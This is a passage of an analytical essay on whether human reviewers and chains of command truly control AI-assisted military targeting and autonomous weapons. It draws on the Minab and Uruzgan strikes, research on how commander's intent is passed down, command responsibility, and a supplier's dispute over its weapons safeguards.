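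It is less clear whether AI contributed. The New York Times reported that investigators examined the possibility. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans, while O'Connor cites media reports of "an over-reliance on AI". Nobody has published evidence that an AI program proposed the school as a target, and an outdated entry could have caused the same mistake without any AI.

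If CNN's sources are right, the software prompted people to check and they did not. Such a prompt is a request to think, Louis and Sutton's third trigger for active thought, but staff under pressure to strike quickly could dismiss it. An alert that blocked approval until someone had looked at a recent image would have been harder to ignore.

### More time to think, or less?

Supporters of targeting software argue that it removes clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Before Maven, people moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

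Cukor's estimate is rough, but it shows that the argument depends on how many targets each analyst has to handle. Suppose that preparing one target used to take an hour, of which analysis took 3 percent, or about two minutes. If software does all the collecting and the analyst still spends an hour on each target, analysis gets about 33 times as long as before. If the analyst has to handle ten times as many targets, each gets six minutes, which is still more than two. The benefit disappears once the number of targets per analyst grows about 33-fold.

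The Scarlet Dragon figures exceed this limit. If 2,000 people in the Iraq cell had spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they would have done the work of 60 full-time analysts. The cell of 20 could do at most a third of that. The comparison is crude, since not everyone in the older cell handled data and the newer software does part of the analysis. But an army that uses the time it saves to cut staff or strike more targets cannot also use that time for deliberation.

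Critics think armies will usually choose speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence, and that "mistakes will be made". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that Israel's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. The Lavender officers described superiors shouting for more targets. Under such pressure, even a reviewer who resists automation bias and doubts a proposal may have no time to investigate it.

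Minab gives some support to both sides. Supporters could argue that software connecting the analyst's note to the target file might have saved the school. Critics could answer that the alerts already existed, and that a force preparing to strike 1,000 targets in a day had little time to act on them. The critics currently have the stronger case, because there is good public evidence of greater speed and smaller staffs but almost none that reviewers spend the saved time on harder questions. This is still an inference about what reviewers do, and direct evidence would come from the armies' own records.

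### The figures that armies have not published

Three measurements would help to show whether approval is more than a formality.

| Measurement | If reviewers deliberate | If approval is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Rises when the software proposes more wrong targets | Stays near zero whatever the software proposes |
| Review time | Longer for doubtful cases than for clear ones | Short and about the same for every case |
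| Audit of approved targets | Finds a smaller share of errors than among the proposals | Finds about the same share of errors |

A low rejection rate can also mean that the software is very good, and a long review may mean only that the file waited in a queue. The audit is the most informative of the three because it measures whether the review removed any errors. It would not have to be large. If independent analysts found that 10 percent of 400 proposals and 5 percent of 400 approved targets were wrong, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

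Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published any of these figures for its targeting software. The nearest substitutes are B.'s figure of 20 seconds, the sample that the Israeli officers described, and the older Pentagon data on Maven. The last two measured the software's proposals rather than the targets people approved. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no reply. The military's updated statement of October 2026 explains its procedure at length but gives no rejection rates or review times.

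The Pentagon could probably calculate some of these figures. Maven carries requests through the chain of command for approval and can store post-strike damage assessments, so it should hold many of the necessary records. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm.

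Investigators checking after a strike may be unable to establish whether a man who died in a collapsed house was a militant. An army would get better evidence by also having a second team review a random sample of approved targets before the strike. That team would need enough time and access to the original intelligence, and it should not see the software's score or the first reviewer's decision.

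## Whether the chain of command secures control

Many military lawyers and officers think the debate pays too much attention to the people who approve targets. A weapon reaches its operator only after engineers have tested it, lawyers have reviewed it and commanders have decided where and when to use it. On this view, human control comes from the whole sequence, so people can control an attack even if nobody judges the individual target.

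The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Armed forces use every weapon under orders and rules of engagement, after testing and legal review.
2. These measures keep the weapon within what the commander intends and the law allows.
3. An identifiable person answers for the result.
4. People therefore control the weapon, even if no operator judges each target.

### The defenders

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in 2019 that writers on autonomous weapons tend to imagine one operator facing one machine, but armed forces divide control of an attack among many people. In a planned air strike, analysts, weapons specialists, a lawyer and a commander have shaped the attack before the pilot takes off. The pilot may never see the target, so if control had to lie with the pilot, many ordinary strikes would count as uncontrolled.

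Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the sequence back to the designers, who choose the training data and decide what the operator's screen will show. Commanders then decide whether to use the weapon at all, and set its area, targets and time limit. Operators guide and observe the weapon and can end an attack. But in some ways they have the least control of the three groups, because they tire, defer to the machine and may have only seconds to act. A limit a commander sets in advance can therefore matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

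Lena Trabucco had made a similar case for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, using a hypothetical strike. A drone detects an enemy vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and prompts its operator for permission to fire. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six civilians. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because a planner had authorised the drone to strike on its own in remote areas and somebody had designed it to fire if the operator did not respond.

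Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of control. They would give machines orders modeled on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out the method. They argue that continuous control wastes an autonomous system's speed and fails as soon as the enemy jams the link.

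In one fictional example, a ground robot carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report any detour that would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, the robot's message does not get through, and the robot goes ahead. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

The example shows why delegation is attractive, because the soldier might have died while the robot waited for permission. But it is a poor guide to weapons. The robot's software gave the mission's purpose priority over one of its limits, and the commander could still review that choice before the journey ended. Once a missile has hit the wrong truck, it is too late for a commander's review to prevent the attack.

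*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier proposal under the same name, would have commanders write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system before launch, after studying its behaviour in simulations. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as missile defences, and speed up those of slow ones, such as undersea drones, so that people could follow each decision. Devitt does not specify which legal limits a directive would have to contain.

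These writers claim less than others who build on their work. Trabucco expressly declines to say that all the stages together amount to meaningful control, and Just Security warns against assuming that control exists where it may not in practice. The stronger claim is closer to the American position in Geneva, that people from the designers to the commander remain responsible in any case.

### Orders, tests and legal reviews

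In the regular forces of a well-organised state, weapons mostly do come with orders and reviews. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Few governments publish these reviews, so outsiders can rarely check what the lawyers examined. Many armed groups have no review procedure, and a unit that loads new recognition software onto its drones at the front may, in effect, be using a weapon that no lawyer has reviewed.

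Even a thorough review covers only the circumstances the reviewers thought of. Just Security concedes that no programme of tests can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts, and that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform. Some limits still work in unforeseen circumstances. A boundary on the search area, for example, restricts the weapon whatever turns out to be inside, but an order to spare the wounded works only if the weapon, or somebody watching, can recognise a wounded soldier.

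### Does the commander's intent get through?

Orders also have to reach the people who carry them out with their meaning intact. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, tested whether this happens in four active-duty American battalions and published the results in 2000.

Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander had a week to write orders for four companies, including a statement of intent, and the company commanders had another week to write their own orders. Shattuck then confronted each company commander with two surprises. In one, the company could not carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's wider purpose. In the other, the company finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they would expect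 each company to do, then compared this with what the company commanders had decided.

The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the experiment's 32 decisions, or 53 percent, matched their intent. The researchers removed three that matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation, and three that differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted. That left 11 matches, or 34 percent. Some of the company commanders had served under their superior for a week and others for as long as 21 months, but the longer-serving ones showed no clear advantage.

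These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, objects that the experiment scored subordinates on whether they reached the commander's own solution. Some armies expect a statement of intent to lead subordinates to one solution, while others treat it as a boundary and accept any solution within it. Stewart points out that the battalion commanders had accepted three of the discarded decisions because the subordinates were "thinking along the right lines", and that nobody checked whether the 15 rejected decisions also fell within the commander's intent. By this standard, anywhere from about half to all of the decisions could have been acceptable.

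The objection is a good one, because staying within the boundary matters more for the control of weapons than copying the commander's plan. But several company commanders made errors even by a looser standard. Some stuck to their assigned task after an event elsewhere had put the whole battalion's purpose at risk, and some disagreed with their superiors about what standard military terms meant. The less successful commanders generally did not refer to the statement of intent at all.

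A commander's intent statement does not always help subordinates much. If it gives the task but not its purpose, they cannot easily tell what to do when the task stops making sense. The US Army expects its commanders to understand the plan two levels up, but Stewart reports that only eight of the 35 intent statements Gary Klein analysed from brigade and battalion exercises explained the higher-level goals. Klein thought the exercises might be to blame, since nobody was playing the higher headquarters.

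An order to a weapon crew may pass through several levels. If each level preserved the commander's intent 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, three levels would preserve it 73 percent of the time. If each preserved it only 53 percent of the time, three levels would preserve it 15 percent of the time. Staffs do better than this if people ask questions and repeat the order back in their own words, because the commander can then notice a misunderstanding.

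An army can convey limits to a weapon more reliably than it can convey purposes. Software applies a boundary or a time limit exactly as the crew entered it, without the distortion of fear, but it cannot work out what the commander meant by a badly written order. Hepworth and colleagues rate commander's intent as only partly applicable to machines, and acknowledge that uncertainty on the battlefield makes that intent harder for a machine to act on.

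### The Uruzgan strike

Defenders of the chain of command could reply that several people review an attack, so one can catch another's mistake. An American strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan tested this on 21 February 2010, when helicopters attacked three vehicles and killed up to 23 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale investigated, and the US military later released about 2,000 pages of documents, including a transcript of what a drone crew said while watching the vehicles.

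People made all the judgements in this case, and no autonomous weapon took part. They had several hours and worked under a full chain of command, so the case shows what the layers of review can miss even without the time pressure of missile defence.

Before dawn, a US special forces team had landed near the village of Khod with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles a few miles away but could not establish that they were hostile, so it could not fire on them under the rules of engagement. A Predator drone took over surveillance of the vehicles. Its crew was in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida studied its video. A controller at Khod passed the crew's reports to the team's commander, who had the authority to order a strike.

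The times below come mainly from *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that reconstructs the night from McHale's report, and from Holder (2021) in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:36 to 05:38 | The analysts report one child and then two; the drone's pilot tells the controller about two "possible" children |
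| 05:45 | The controller says the team has declared an "AirTIC", a precautionary request for aircraft |
| 06:30 | Two helicopter crews take off, believing that the enemy is already attacking the team |
| 07:10 | An analyst writes that the vehicles are "too far away" to be outflanking the troops; the drone crew does not pass this on |
| Shortly after 08:00 | A military lawyer reaches the operations centre at Kandahar |
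| 08:20 | A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, telephones Kandahar about a strike |
| 08:46 | The helicopters attack and destroy all three vehicles |
| Within 25 minutes | Observers report women and then children at the scene |

The passengers were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. They had no weapons, but the drone crew had reported rifles and treated a stop for morning prayers as a sign that the men were Taliban. When the convoy turned away from Khod, the crew and the controller discussed whether it was circling round to attack or leaving the area, but not whether it might be carrying civilians.

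The analysts were best placed to correct this because they had examined the video separately and doubted that the vehicles were approaching the troops. But they had no direct line to the controller, so they had to relay their doubts through the crew whose interpretation they were questioning. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption also occurred at other points. For example, the helicopter crews heard a precaution described as an emergency.

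The headquarters at Kandahar could also watch the drone's video. The captain on duty overnight had been in the post for three weeks. The three officers there who outranked the captain were asleep, and the captain saw no reason to wake them. Nobody made an entry in the mission log for about two hours, and neither headquarters consulted its lawyers during the night. In the morning, a call from the colonel at Bagram added pressure, and the commander at Kandahar understood it as guidance to use lethal force. The colonel testified that it made sense to act while the vehicles were in open country, away from houses.

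U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) blames inaccurate reports from the drone crew and "poorly functioning" command posts, which did not give the team's commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the official summary also states that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, although observers had seen two children before the strike.

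The rules of engagement did not prevent the strike either. They allowed an attack on anyone who showed hostile intent, which meant an imminent threat of force, but "imminent" did not have to mean immediate. The crew could keep describing the vehicles as a threat as long as they might turn back towards Khod. By the time of the strike, the vehicles had been driving away for hours. Holder puts them 12 kilometres from the troops in one passage and 21 in another.

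Holder thinks the people involved treated the rules as a checklist of weapons, men of fighting age and a tactical manoeuvre, and stopped asking whether they were right about the passengers. Holder writes that McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though the strike went against the intention of a 2009 directive meant to reduce civilian deaths. Holder wrote the study for the campaign group Article 36 and admits that one incident cannot show how common this behaviour is. The transcript still supports Holder's description of this crew.

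The chain of command did delay the strike that night. The rules kept the gunship from firing at about five in the morning, and the team's commander then waited almost four hours. Everyone had time to discover the mistake, but most of them spent it looking for confirmation. Readers cannot judge from this case how often chains of command fail, because armed forces do not normally publish transcripts of strikes that somebody stopped.

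The case shows that adding reviewers is not enough. A reviewer can prevent a mistaken attack only if they have evidence that does not depend on the person who made the error and can reach whoever decides in time. An autonomous weapon could make this harder. If its software labels a vehicle hostile and everyone up the chain sees only that label, they are in the same position as the officers who relied on the drone crew, and they may have no equivalent of the Florida analysts to disagree with the label.

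### Who answers for the result?

The remaining premise is that an identifiable person answers for what the weapon does. Lawyers often have in mind command responsibility, under which a court can convict commanders of crimes their subordinates committed. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the main requirements in 1998. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. He or she must also have known, or had reason to know, about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators.

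Commanders are not automatically responsible for everything their subordinates do. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced in commanding troops in a foreign country from a distance.

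Command responsibility does not fit an autonomous weapon, because a subordinate in the legal sense is someone who can commit a crime. A machine has no criminal intent, and a commander cannot punish it. The doctrine still covers commanders who let their operators misuse a weapon. If the weapon picks the wrong target, prosecutors would have to charge the commander or someone else directly. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about how the weapon would behave is often not a crime. The state may still owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

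The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stronger conclusion in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. Sparrow assumes that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, then considers who that might be when a highly autonomous weapon kills civilians:

- The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such mistakes, and cannot predict everything that a system capable of learning will do.
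- The commander ordered the weapon's use but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it becomes to blame the commander for its choices.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nothing that people did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that using such weapons would therefore be wrong. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

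Hepworth and colleagues reply that every use of a weapon results from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This shows that people caused the deaths, but not that any of them deserves blame. On Devitt's summary of the usual conditions, a person is morally responsible only if they decided freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. In a long chain, many people can each meet some of these conditions without anyone meeting them all.

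A better reply is that commanders who cannot foresee what a weapon will do are to blame for using it at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition likewise locates the fault in an earlier choice. This explains who is responsible when a commander is reckless, but not when engineers tested the weapon well, the commander used it carefully, and it still made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

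Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller addressed that case in 2016 by comparing weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain level of risk, because making it perfectly safe would be impossible or absurdly expensive. If that level was reasonable and the engineers met it, a collapse in a freak storm may be nobody's fault, and we do not conclude that building bridges is wrong. The comparison weakens Sparrow's assumption that someone must be to blame for every death. It also sets a demanding condition, that the chain of command decide how many mistakes are acceptable and then measure whether the weapon stays below that number. Civilians in a war zone, unlike most people at risk from a bridge, may not benefit from the thing that endangers them.

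The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and confused pilots had to take over. The recommendation to reprimand a Patriot tactical director after the 2003 shootdown fits this pattern.

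Blame for the Uruzgan strike went further up the chain of command. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that he also ordered a broad review of counterinsurgency training. Senior officers can therefore be held responsible for a failure in the chain if an investigator examines the headquarters as well as the crew. But these penalties were administrative and came three months after the deaths. Holding people responsible contributes to control only if the prospect of it makes them more careful beforehand, and experiments on whether it does have had mixed results.

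### Are soldiers any easier to control?

Defenders of the chain of command also compare autonomous weapons to soldiers, whom commanders cannot steer either. An infantry patrol goes out of sight, finds its own targets and sometimes kills the wrong people, yet nobody says the army has given up human control over it. They argue that if orders, training and discipline are enough to control soldiers, orders, programming and tests may be enough to control machines.

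Soldiers, however, can understand what an order is for. A soldier ordered to stop all trucks on a road knows without being told that the commander did not mean a truck full of wounded children. Soldiers can also refuse. During the My Lai massacre in March 1968, in which American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians, got them out and reported the killings. An army can program a weapon to reject certain targets, but only targets somebody has thought of beforehand.

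My Lai also shows how little these abilities guarantee. Most of the soldiers who took part understood that they were shooting unarmed people. The threat of punishment is also a weak control if the chain of command seldom carries it out. Officers covered up the massacre for more than a year, and courts martial convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, and acquitted the company commander, Captain Ernest Medina.

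Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has used such failures to argue that robots might one day behave better than soldiers. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. A robot does not take revenge for a dead friend or have to shoot first to save its own life.

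Arkin is right to compare machines with real soldiers, who panic and tire, instead of ideal ones. But a machine without anger can still be wrong, and a fault in recognition software is present in every weapon that runs it, whereas a soldier who panics endangers the people nearby. Hepworth and colleagues want to command machines much as officers command people, but they accept that the mutual trust behind mission command does not extend to machines. A commander can have confidence in a machine that has performed well, but the machine has no loyalty or shared experience to guide it in situations its instructions don't cover.

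The comparison between machines and soldiers therefore justifies less delegation than it seems to. Armies can give soldiers short, general orders because they rely on them to recognize the exceptions. For a machine, someone has to list the exceptions in advance, which may be possible for an attack on warships in the open sea but is hardly possible in a town.

### A limit from outside the chain

Everyone discussed so far belongs to the armed forces or answers to them. In early 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, refused to give up its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today reported that the company faced coercive action in response.

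The dispute raises a problem for the theory of embedded judgement. If designers' decisions are part of human control, a designer's judgement that a model is unfit for a certain use should count too. A department that can compel the designer to drop this judgement has removed one of the layers of human control the theory relies on. A company may also know of failures in its model that a commander does not, and a contract can require the army to negotiate before it extends the model to a new use.

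The department also has a serious case. Voters did not choose the company, and its managers cannot see the military situation or be court-martialed for what happens in a battle. A government might reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its forces may carry out. The army can also get around the supplier's limit by buying a different model from a company with fewer restrictions. The limit covers only one company's product, whereas a law would bind every supplier and the army itself.

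The case shows that the chain of command does not readily accept checks it cannot overrule. This is understandable in an organisation that needs obedience, but it means that outside limits are more durable when they come from legislatures and courts.

### What the conclusion needs

The premise about orders and reviews is the most likely of the three to hold, at least for regular forces. The premise that these measures limit the weapon holds for boundaries, time limits and other instructions a machine can apply by itself. It is much less likely to hold for purposes and exceptions, which people misunderstand and software may not represent at all. Somebody can usually be named as answerable, but blaming that person is fair only if they could have known the risk and done something about it.

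Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish control. In the earlier loitering munition example, the army had tested the weapon, and the commander had set sensible limits and would have answered for the result, but the munition could still destroy an ambulance that nobody was in a position to notice. The argument also needs the premise that someone in the chain can learn the facts that would make a particular attack wrong in time to act on them.

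Just Security comes close to this when it asks states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. An army could do this before each mission by listing the facts that would rule out the attack, such as the presence of children, and naming who would detect them and how that person would stop the attack. A captain can answer these questions from the radar picture before switching a ship's guns to automatic for ten minutes over an empty sea. Before the Uruzgan strike, analysts in Florida had seen children, but they had no authority to stop the strike and no direct line to the controller at Khod.
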